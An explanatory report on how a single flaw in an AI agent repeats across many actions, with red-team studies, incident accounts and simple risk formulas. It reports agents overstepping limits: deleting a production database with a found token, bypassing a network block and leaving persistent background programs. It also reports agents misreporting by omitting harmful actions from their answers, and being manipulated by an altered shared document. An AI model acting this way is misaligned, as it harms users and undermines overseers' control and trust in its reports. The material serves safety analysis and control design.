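# How AI Agents Repeat a Single Flaw at Scale: Spam, Discrimination and the Controls That Limit the Damage

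## What it means for an agent's flaw to scale

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions through tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a database, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, look for sales leads and sort applications. Much of their appeal is that they work quickly and that an owner can run many copies at once, but this also multiplies their mistakes. A flaw scales when a single fault in a model, an instruction or a tool produces a large number of harmful actions. For example, an agent with the wrong rule for one case tends to get every similar case wrong until somebody notices and stops it.

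How an agent's flaw scales has become a practical question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and common while the safety practices around them remain immature.

### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. If a shop uses an agent for refund requests, for example, the software gives the model the shop's instructions, the customer's email and a list of available tools. The model outputs a next step, such as searching for the order in the sales database. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and outputs another step, such as paying the refund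 or asking the customer for a photograph. This repeats until the output marks the request as closed. Verbs such as "read" and "decide" are shorthand for this computation, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of thirty widely used agents, includes the same caution about its own vocabulary.

A chatbot and an agent can run on the same model, but with a chatbot a person decides what to do with the output. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio observes that with a chatbot "the human is in the loop", whereas an agent can work on a problem for hours or days. If a chatbot drafts an insulting letter, the person who asked for it reads the draft, sometimes carelessly, and decides whether to post it. An agent with an email account sends the letter itself. Staufer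 and colleagues note that chatbots often do harm when people act on their output, while agents can do harm directly. IBM's *Beyond the black box* (2026) describes the same change for companies, where a failure that used to end in a wrong output can now reach accounts and customers. Agents in general also leave people less time to step in, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

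No sharp line separates agents from other software. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, uses the word "agenticness" for how well a system can pursue complicated goals in complicated settings, adapting as it goes and with little direct supervision. Counting agents still requires a cut-off. For their index, Staufer and colleagues required that a system make at least three tool calls on its own, accept a high-level task without step-by-step directions, have write access to a computer, choose its own tools and adapt to new tasks.

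A program that scores job applications by a fixed procedure is not an agent by that test, however many people it rejects. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) distinguish systems that follow a procedure somebody laid down, which most research on automated decision-making has studied, from more agentic systems, which receive a task without instructions on how to do it. They expect many of the harms of automated decisions to carry over to agents. That expectation matters because much of the best evidence on discrimination comes from automated screening tools that are not agents.

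### Instances and operators

An instance is one running copy of an agent. Under the stricter definition in *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an instance corresponds to a context window (the text the model can take into account at one time) together with the user who started it, so two people chatting with the same chatbot have two instances. The paper compares instances to aircraft. A tail number identifies one Boeing 747 with its own maintenance history, but some facts about that plane are true of every 747.

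Chan and colleagues treat instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as the same user's bank account. Nothing one independent instance does changes what another does, but their errors can still be related. A thousand instances with the same model and the same faulty instruction can all make the same mistake without communicating. An instance can also start further instances. Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical influence campaign in which one instance creates many "descendants", each targeting a single person.

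The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent up and gives it its goal and permissions. Shavit and colleagues distinguish between the model developer, who trains the underlying model, the system deployer, who connects it to tools and writes its standing instructions, and the user, who starts a particular instance and tells it what to do. A company that configures an agent to write to its own sales leads is both deployer and user, and "operator" covers both roles. The model developer is usually a separate party, and a fault in its model can affect the agents of operators who have no connection to one another.

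### Where bad actions come from

A misaligned action departs from what the operator intended or from the norms that the agent ought to respect. It can happen without an attacker. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, writes in an essay on interacting agents that an agent's actions may conflict with its user's intention or values simply because nobody can predict well which steps it will take towards a goal. Bad actions have at least four sources, which call for different remedies.

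The operator may have specified the goal poorly. Suppose a company wants good relations with its customers and tells its agent to get as many replies as possible. The agent may then message strangers, because that raises the number of replies. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification, meaning that the stated goal is an imperfect proxy for the real one. They cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Some gap of this kind is close to unavoidable because, as Shavit and colleagues note, what people tell an agent about their preferences is almost always unclear or incomplete. People don't want to explain their whole background to get help with a simple task. Shavit and colleagues suggest that developers give agents sensible defaults, such as assuming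 that users would rather not have their money spent.

In other cases the goal is sound, but an instruction is lost or misunderstood. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user finds out too late for a refund. Instructions can also be lost during long tasks. When software shortens earlier text to fit the context window, it may discard the one line that told the agent to write only to existing customers, and the agent's later work can still look diligent.

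Learned bias comes from the model's training. *What is algorithmic bias?*, an explainer for IBM by Jonker and Rogers (2024), defines algorithmic bias as systematic errors in machine learning algorithms that produce unfair or discriminatory outcomes. Because the errors are systematic, they keep falling on the same people instead of partly cancelling out over many cases, as random errors do. Bengio and colleagues give an example of how a model can learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to play a coin-collecting game on levels where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A model trained on a firm's past hiring could go wrong in a similar way, by favouring whatever past hires had in common over the ability to do the job.

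Such a bias can affect more than an agent's final yes-or-no decision. IBM's *Discriminatory actions risk for AI* also points to the sources an agent consults, the resources it selects and the actions it takes. IBM's *Introduce data bias risk for AI* adds that an agent that modifies a dataset or database can introduce a bias that it or other users of the data may later act on.

The remaining source is deliberate misuse, where an agent floods inboxes or keeps certain people out because its operator wants it to. Agents may make this problem worse, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that they often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots. But misuse calls for deterring dishonest operators, while the flaws discussed here are poor goals, lost instructions and learned biases, which honest operators need a way to find and correct.

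Recipients, though, can't tell whether the harm was deliberate. An unwanted email reads the same whether its sender ordered a mass mailing or lost control of an agent, and a rejection letter doesn't show whether prejudice or a bad training set caused it. Recipients may not even know that software was involved, since Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not by default disclose to outsiders that they are AI. A control on the recipient's side, such as a mail provider's cap on messages from one sender, therefore works without anyone having to establish intent.

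### A clerk and an agent make the same mistake

Suppose a city housing office requires applicants to have lived in the city for two years, but a clerk thinks the requirement is five. The clerk wrongly turns away people who have lived there for three or four years, but can get through only so many files a day and sometimes makes an exception for a sympathetic case. A colleague who knows the rule lets similar applicants through. Before long, a rejected applicant whose friend got a flat on the same terms asks to see the supervisor. These checks tend to limit the damage, though none is dependable and offices have applied bad rules for years in spite of them.

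An agent given the same wrong rule applies it all day without slowing down. No better-informed colleague is there to correct it, because the other instances have the same instruction. The angry applicant's letter may go to an inbox that the agent itself handles, and the agent will then reply at once, politely restating the five-year rule. The complaint changes nothing unless someone has built a way for complaints to reach a person or change the instruction.

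An agent's flaw tends to recur without repeating exactly. SIPRI's essay notes that current systems are non-deterministic, so the same input does not always lead to the same output, and Chan and colleagues observe in their work on IDs that separate instances can behave differently. An agent might misapply the residence rule to only three applicants in ten, which spares the others but makes the fault harder to spot in a handful of test cases. A shared flaw can also be easier to fix than many separate ones, because correcting a shared instruction can reach every instance that uses it, whereas an office with a hundred misinformed clerks has to retrain each of them.

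### Early statements of the concern

Researchers raised the worry before there were many agents to worry about. Chan, Salganik and colleagues identified four characteristics that make a system more agentic, particularly in combination:

- underspecification, meaning that the system can reach a goal without being told how
- directness of impact, meaning that no human mediates its actions
- goal-directedness
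- long-term planning

In a 2023 paper, Chan and colleagues use a literature review to illustrate how a more agentic system leaves a person with less control. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the notes, whereas a person using a more agentic system supplies a topic and has no say over which papers count as relevant. They anticipated that even systems making low-stakes decisions could cause harm through many actions that each seem inconsequential but together are destructive and hard to repair. They call these harms systemic and delayed. They also insist that calling a system agentic shifts no responsibility away from people, and they compare the case to an employer's liability for negligent hiring.

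In their white paper, Shavit and colleagues describe "correlated failures", in which many AI systems fail at the same time or in the same way because they rely on similar data or algorithms. They imagine a lender whose loan-approval chatbots fail one per cent of the time, with a few employees to handle those cases. If a shared fault disables every chatbot at once, the employees cannot cope and lending stops. Similarly, a bias in training data that many developers use could harm people across society, rather than remain a defect of individual systems. The premise that many systems share data or algorithms looks firmer now than it did in 2023, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on just three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

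IBM's *Misaligned actions risk for AI*, an entry in the company's public atlas of AI risks, briefly defined the individual bad action in 2025. It lists several ways such actions can arise, including applying learned goals to situations they do not fit, using an agent beyond its intended purpose, selecting tools in a biased way, and deception, though a flaw can repeat without deception. The entry does not address how often a misaligned action might recur. Chan and colleagues and the OpenAI team reasoned about repetition in advance, largely from the behaviour of earlier systems and from hypothetical cases, so their papers establish that the concern is coherent but do not measure its size.

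### Harm by volume and harm by pattern

Small wrongs can add up in more than one way, and spam and discrimination make a useful pair because they do so differently.

Spam does harm through volume. One unwanted message wastes a few seconds of its recipient's time, but ten thousand waste the time of ten thousand people, bury the mail they wanted and damage the sender's reputation. Each recipient can see at once that the message is unwelcome and can complain the same day, but outsiders can't easily tell whether five or fifty thousand were sent.

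An agent's discrimination appears in the pattern of its decisions. Suppose an agent screens job applications from 500 men and 500 women, and puts forward 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The other 400 men and 440 women receive the same polite refusal. No single letter looks suspicious, because most applicants of either sex received one. If the agent had put women forward at the same rate as men, 40 more women would have reached the next stage, but the decisions alone do not show which 40. A woman who was rejected because of the bias therefore cannot tell that it was the reason, and has little reason to complain.

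The gap in the totals does not prove discrimination either, since the two groups may have differed in some way that matters for the job, but it is the only thing in this example that would prompt anyone to ask. Volume increases the number of people wronged, but it also makes the wrong measurable, because among ten applicants a gap of this kind could easily be chance. Seeing the pattern requires comparing the outcomes of many applicants by group. The applicants cannot do that from their own letters, but the operator can if it has kept the records and thinks to check them.

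## How one flaw produces many harmful actions

A single mistake can multiply in four ways. One agent can repeat it across its own tasks. Other instances with the same model and instructions can make it at the same time. The fault can also be in a component that many operators share, so that unrelated agents make the same mistake. Finally, agents can pass a mistake on through messages or shared files. Real cases often combine these routes.

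### Repetition inside one agent's loop

If a bad instruction causes an agent's first wrong action, that instruction is normally still in the text the model receives before its second action. A badly written task may also never look finished, so the agent continues until the software stops it.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues documented a simple case in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 they set up six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools, timers and messaging channels, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. One agent was told early on to check email and respond when appropriate. It answered the same emails over and over because nobody had told it when an email counted as dealt with. Each reply could have seemed reasonable on its own. The researchers refined the instruction over several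 days, first telling the agent to devise its own way of tracking what it had answered and finally restricting it to unread emails.

OpenClaw can also repeat an instruction on a timer. By default, it prompts the agent every thirty minutes to follow a checklist, so the agent would receive a wrong instruction in that checklist 48 times a day without anyone sending it.

The team then tried to trap agents in loops. When a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, Ash stopped after about three minutes. The researcher next asked for a check that would alter the file. Ash handed the job to two small background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down later, but it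 left both programs running.

In another attempt, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's every message. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reported that the exchange lasted nine days or more and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The current version reports that it lasted about an hour before the agents ended it themselves. The older figure still circulates, for instance in a survey called *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026). An hour of chat between two agents is a minor harm. The background programs are more worrying because they keep running after the model has moved on to other work, even if it never repeats the mistake.

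Loops repeat many times because people check on an agent less often than it acts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes this gap in its definition of an agentic system and gives a hypothetical example of a loop that sends 10,000 unintended requests to another program. Willison (2026) describes a real case in which an agent annotated its commands with "Keep looping until we clear everything old" while its owner was telling it to stop.

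### Parallel instances with the same instructions

If an ordinary situation triggers a flaw in one instance of an agent, the same situation can trigger it in every similar instance. Measuring how often this happens requires running the same agent on the same task many times, which a team at Cornell University did in May 2026.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to harmless errors. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or analysing the data at a web address, and simulated seven kinds of error, including a missing file, a website that refused further requests, and a 404, the standard reply for a page that does not exist. Nobody attacked the agents or hid anything malicious in the tasks. The team looked for "accidental meltdowns", meaning unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to such an error.

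In 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with errors, or 65 per cent, the agent did at least one thing rated medium or high severity. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports to the user. In 406 successful runs without errors, the team found that the same agents produced only one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity.

In one run, a website kept rejecting an agent's requests for a dataset. The agent looked for copies elsewhere, found the site owner's CV, and used the email address on it to send the owner an unsolicited request for the data. The researchers had supplied a simulated email tool, so the message reached nobody. One such email is hardly offensive, and a student might well send the same one. But a site owner would object if a broken link led a few thousand agents to send one each.

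The 404 task best shows how parallel instances behave. The team ran it 120 times on each of four harnesses, always with OpenAI's GPT-5. A harness is the software that runs the model in a loop and supplies its tools and standing instructions. The table shows how many of the 120 runs on each harness had each behaviour at medium or high severity.

| Behaviour | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
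|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting outsiders, or preparing to | 0 | 40 | 65 | 8 |
| Probing websites for the missing file | 0 | 18 | 83 | 49 |
| Making false or unsupported claims | 2 | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| Weakening the security of a connection | 37 | 3 | 4 | 26 |

Given the same task, the same model tended to search widely and approach strangers on the HAL harness, but to misreport what it had found on the Codex harness. Rewording the user's request barely changed how often agents melted down, and giving the models more "thinking effort" did not help. An operator who runs a thousand copies on one harness should therefore expect many failures of the same kind, even if users phrase their requests differently.

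The researchers planted an error in every run behind the 65 per cent figure, so it is not a rate for everyday work. Three of the harnesses also had full access to the machine, and "medium severity" covers fairly mild conduct, such as drafting an email without sending it. A language model graded the runs. In one check, experts agreed with its labels for 96.5 per cent of the behaviours, but a second model labelled only 82 per cent of 150 meltdown runs as meltdowns. GPT-5, the main model, is no longer OpenAI's newest. In smaller tests, five of the thirteen behaviours became more common from one generation of OpenAI's models to the next, and a pilot with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 found medium- or high-severity behaviour in 53 of 80 runs.

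### A fault in a component that many operators share

Many operators use the same harnesses, models, tools and templates, so a flaw in one of these, such as a tendency to email strangers, can appear in many unrelated companies. Suppose a vendor's sample instruction for sales agents reads "follow up until the customer replies". In one small shop this would annoy a few people, but if thousands of shops copied the template, their agents would all pester customers who had chosen not to answer. Suppliers can also change a component without the operator doing anything, so an agent that passed its tests may behave differently a day later.

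One of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied, Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI hosts. When researchers asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong newspaper owner Jimmy Lai, or about research into topics that language models avoid, Quinn's answers broke off with the message "unknown error". The cause was in the provider's service, where Quinn's owner could not see or change it. The researchers reported the problem for only one agent, but other operators who sent similar questions to the same service would presumably have had it too.

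A repair to a shared component can spread as widely as a flaw in it. Scheduled jobs on the team's agents often failed to run until an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February fixed the problem.

The best comparison for the scale of damage one flaw can cause is the internet outages of October and November 2025, which started with a minor bug at a major provider that many of the biggest internet services relied on to manage their traffic. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional worldwide cascade of agent failures in 2028 and models its beginning on those outages. AI agents have similar dependencies, since nearly all those in the index by Staufer and colleagues rely on three families of models. Switching to another company's model may not remove the problem entirely, because different models sometimes err on the same cases.

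### Spread from one agent to another

Agents that work together read each other's messages and files. Syed and colleagues note that current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. One agent's mistake can therefore become part of another's instructions.

In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for the group's chat server and to store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added rules, including an instruction to try to get other agents to shut down. Ash followed the altered rules roughly half the time. It also extended the attack without instruction from the researcher or the document, by sending the link to another agent, Jarvis, and explaining what the document meant.

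Email can spread a false claim even further. A researcher posing as Ash's owner gave the agent an invented, defamatory warning about someone and told it to share the warning widely. Ash sent it to its full mailing list, and within minutes recipients were asking about it. These cases show that such spread can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates, and they let untrusted people message the agents directly, which OpenClaw advises against.

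Shared memory can spread one agent's error to others without any attacker. In the pilot by Jha and colleagues, an agent found a way around a network block while looking for a dataset that did not exist. It saved working instructions for the bypass in a project memory that persists for later agents. In its final answer, the agent mentioned the bypass but not that it had saved the instructions, so a user who objected to the bypass would have had no reason to look for them. Any later agent that followed them would repeat the first agent's error.

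Agents may also confirm each other's mistakes. A second agent adds little as a check if it relies on the same faulty evidence as the first. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the story, and one praised the other's judgement as "good redundancy". But they had settled the matter by asking the chat account that was under suspicion. If the warning had been true, the impostor would have answered, and both agents would have believed him.

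Errors have more chances to enter a longer chain of agents. *MA-Mesh* (2026) presents a design for teams of agents that recover from faults. Its tests deliberately corrupt an agent's output before the next agent uses it, with a default probability of 20 per cent. If each corruption is independent, work that passes through five such handovers has about a two-in-three chance of being corrupted at least once. That rate is a stress-test setting, and real error rates may be much lower.

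The channels for this kind of spread are already large. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that more than 1.5 million agents registered within a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and that they posted over 100,000 messages to each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

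### Why a common cause matters

A shared component, such as a model, an instruction or a tool, is called a common cause when a fault in it makes many actions go wrong together. A common cause can make the outcome far less predictable even if the average number of errors stays the same.

Suppose that an operator's agents take n actions and that each is wrong with probability p. Score an action 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p), where variance means the average squared distance from the mean. Let c be the correlation between any two scores. It is 0 if the actions go wrong independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Each action can be paired with n − 1 others, and correlation adds cp(1 − p) to the total for every such pairing. Adding everything up gives:

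Variance of the number wrong = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)c]

If an agent takes 10,000 actions, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the mean number of errors is 100, whether or not the errors are correlated. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so the operator will almost always get between 70 and 130 errors. If they are fully correlated, all 10,000 actions go wrong 1 per cent of the time and none go wrong the other 99 per cent, which makes the standard deviation about 995. If the 10,000 actions are one day's work, staff who can correct 150 errors a day would nearly always cope with independent errors, but fully correlated ones would overwhelm them on one day in 100, as in the lending example by Shavit and colleagues.

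Even a small correlation can greatly increase the standard deviation, because the formula multiplies the correlation by n − 1. With c at only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 10 to 100, as large as the mean. Relative to its mean, the total is then as unpredictable as if the agents had taken just 99 independent actions.

The outreach counts from *Agent Meltdowns* allow a rough estimate of c, the correlation between instances. Agents contacted outsiders, or prepared to, in 54 per cent of runs on HAL, 33 per cent on Codex, 7 per cent on Magentic-One and none on Claw Code. Suppose an operator picks one of the four at random and runs many instances on it. If the first instance emails a stranger, the operator has probably picked HAL or Codex, so the next instance is more likely to do the same. This gives a correlation of about 0.25. The estimate rests on one task and four harnesses, so it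 can't be assumed to hold in other settings, but it is 25 times the correlation of 0.01 that already made the standard deviation ten times larger.

The formula simplifies by giving every action the same chance of error and every pair of actions the same correlation. Among real agents, errors are more strongly correlated between instances that share an instruction than between those that share only a model. The formula also leaves out how easily people notice the errors. Ten thousand identical emails in one morning are hard to miss and may need only one repair. This advantage disappears if each wrong action looks normal, as a polite rejection letter does. Correlation can also make testing misleading, because a test run when the common cause is absent may find no errors.

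### What slows repetition

An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, even with the same model and task. On the 404 task, 55 of the 120 HAL runs involved no serious attempt to contact outsiders. This variation spares some people, but an action that an agent takes in one run out of twenty will still happen about 500 times for an operator with 10,000 cases. It also does little to stop someone who keeps trying. When Ash refused to follow the altered constitution, the researcher reworded the rules, sometimes using the refusal as a guide, and Ash eventually complied every time.

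Differences in agents' circumstances can stop a mistake from spreading. Doug had learned to download research papers, and a researcher asked it to teach Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no web browser and the website treated its requests as suspicious. Mira had to diagnose the problem and find another way. Doug's advice was sound, but bad advice can fail to transfer for the same reason.

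Corrections can also fail to carry over from one conversation to another. When a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash noticed that the account number was still the researcher's and refused his requests. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. This time, Ash accepted the false name and deleted its own memory files on his instructions.

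Agents sometimes correct themselves. Flux once mistook its own posts for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare the two, but sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. An agent can also protect every agent further down the chain by refusing to pass something on. When one researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents, it refused more than fourteen variations of this and similar tricks.

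Self-correction is easy to override, however. The agent that saved its bypass instructions had at first stopped and recorded that the network was blocking it. It continued because the user had turned on a mode that makes the agent persist until it reaches its goal. Across the pilot, Jha and colleagues counted 52 medium- or high-severity behaviours with this mode on, against 39 in the same number of runs with it off. An operator who turns on such a mode to finish more tasks also prolongs some bad runs that would have ended on their own.

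## How much harm accumulates before anyone stops it

If a faulty agent does not stop on its own, the damage depends on how fast it works and how long people take to stop it. An operator can estimate the damage with a short calculation, either before deploying the agent or after something has gone wrong.

### A simple estimate

The number of harmful actions is roughly:

Harmful actions = action rate × harmful share × exposure window + harmful actions still queued

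The action rate is the combined rate for all instances, and the harmful share is the fraction of their actions that do harm. The exposure window runs from the first harmful action to the last. It is the total time taken to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop every instance.

Suppose a company runs 200 instances of a sales agent, each sending 12 messages a minute. The agent misreads a column in the customer list, so half of the messages go to people who have asked the company not to write. Together, the instances send 1,200 unwanted messages a minute. Complaints reach a manager after three hours. She takes 45 minutes to check them and get permission to halt the campaign, and a technician takes another 15 to shut down the agents. Over those four hours, the agents send 288,000 unwanted messages.

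| Change | Unwanted messages |
|---|---|
| None | 288,000 |
| Half the action rate | 144,000 |
| Half the harmful share | 144,000 |
| Half the exposure window | 144,000 |
| Half the time to notice only | 180,000 |
| Half the time to decide only | 261,000 |
| Half the time to stop only | 279,000 |

Halving the rate, the share or the window has the same effect because the formula multiplies them, and halving any two would leave 72,000 messages. The window is the sum of its parts, so shortening the longest part helps most. This company would gain far more from an earlier warning than from a faster off switch. A company that notices problems at once but needs three managers to approve a shutdown would gain more from speeding up the approvals.

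Queued actions can do as much harm as the actions agents have already taken. If the agents also scheduled one follow-up to each recipient through an outside mail service, shutting down the agents would not cancel the follow-ups. Unless somebody cleared the queue, another 288,000 unwanted messages would go out the next morning.

Changing one term can change another, which the table does not account for. Suppose the manager reacts to the hundredth complaint, however long it takes to arrive. At half the sending rate, that complaint takes six hours to arrive instead of three, and the agents still send 216,000 unwanted messages before she notices. Only the final hour produces fewer messages, so the total falls to 252,000 instead of 144,000. A rate cap, such as the token bucket that many online services use, therefore helps most when the operator's checks do not depend on the number of complaints.

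### Speed and human reaction time

In the example, the manager and the technician need an hour between them to respond once they know about the problem, and in that hour 72,000 unwanted messages go out. With agents ten times as fast, the total would be 720,000. To keep it at 72,000, they would have to finish in six minutes, but people don't read complaints or make decisions ten times faster because their software is faster. A faster agent may attract complaints sooner, but this shortens only the time it takes to notice the problem.

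Some agents already work too fast for anyone to intervene midway. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a user who took 30 seconds to understand what was happening and stop it would lose about 14,000 files. Stopping an agent can also take longer than pressing a key, as it did for the Meta researcher who had to switch off her computer to keep an OpenClaw agent from emptying her inbox.

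An error that wastes a little money each day can also become expensive if nobody checks. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400, when the whole arrangement should have cost about $30. The waste came to about $13 a day, so a check in the first week would have prevented nearly all of it.

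### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Automated share trading provides a well-documented precedent. Knight Capital Americas was a US broker whose trading made up about ten per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault caused its software to place millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, investigated. The account below follows its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

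The fault was in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. SMARS still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, the unused code could no longer detect when an order was complete.

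In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new software reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, so that the flag would switch on only the new function. It installed the update over several days from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check.

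Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 that day, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them, so nobody acted on the warning.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending small orders for each customer's order no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not relay this to SMARS.

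Senior staff at Knight saw unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

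Knight's technology team looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. At one point they tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that had it. This made matters worse, because those servers still contained the old code, and the flag now activated Power Peg on them as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of the exposure window. It also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called the first enforcement of its rule on brokers' access to markets.

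Knight's staff noticed the symptoms quickly, but they spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause and trying to fix it while SMARS stayed connected to the market. The company had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If staff had disconnected it after five minutes and investigated afterwards, there would have been roughly 440,000 executions instead of 4 million, based on the average rate of about 89,000 a minute.

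SMARS followed fixed instructions and was not an AI agent, so the case is not evidence of how often agents go wrong. But Knight's staff overlooked messages, could not see the limit and repaired the wrong servers, and those failures would have been just as costly with an agent in place of SMARS. The SEC warned that, without proper controls, the speed of automated trading could "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

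### Harm from one irreversible act

Knight's losses grew with the number of trades, but an agent can also do great damage with a single action. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted production data in a single action at PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

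The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The volume contained the live database, and the agent's single request deleted it in nine seconds, apparently along with its backups.

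When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without having access to what caused its earlier output. The rest of Crane's account is more useful because it shows that the agent had standing rules against destructive commands, but nothing between the agent and the database enforced them.

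The agent's first harmful action did all the damage, so running the agent at half the speed or stopping it in half the time would not have saved the database. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing.

The consequences grew the longer the data was missing. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

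Railway later recovered the database, according to Tom's Hardware and Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway kept separate disaster backups. Crane and Railway both had reputations to protect, and they disagree about how much choice Railway gave customers over what a token could do. But they agree that one request deleted the volume immediately and that Railway's API offered no way to undo it.

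Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, and the company has since extended the delay to requests from software. Customers can cancel a deletion during that time, whereas Crane had at most nine seconds to react.

The number of actions still matters for this kind of harm, because each action is another chance of disaster. If each action independently has a small probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in 100,000, that probability is about 1 per cent for 1,000 actions and 63 per cent for 100,000. Catastrophes with a common cause would tend to occur together. An operator therefore needs to know both the likely number of harmful actions and the worst thing a single action could do with the agent's permissions.

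### How severe reported failures are

Al Hasan and Biswas provide some evidence of how serious coding agents' failures can be. They started with 16,586 problem reports from the public repositories of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They filtered these with three language models and a manual review, and confirmed 547 safety failures, all of which arose in ordinary work without an attacker.

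Each incident received a grade from 1 to 5. The top grade, critical, meant immediate and irreversible harm, such as deleting 3,000 lines of working code. High meant severe damage that people could repair with a lot of manual work. 150 incidents were rated critical and 176 high, together 60 per cent of the total. Agents deleted data, code or system files without permission in 134 incidents. Only two incidents involved an agent stuck in a loop of failed tool calls, although users may stop such an agent without reporting it.

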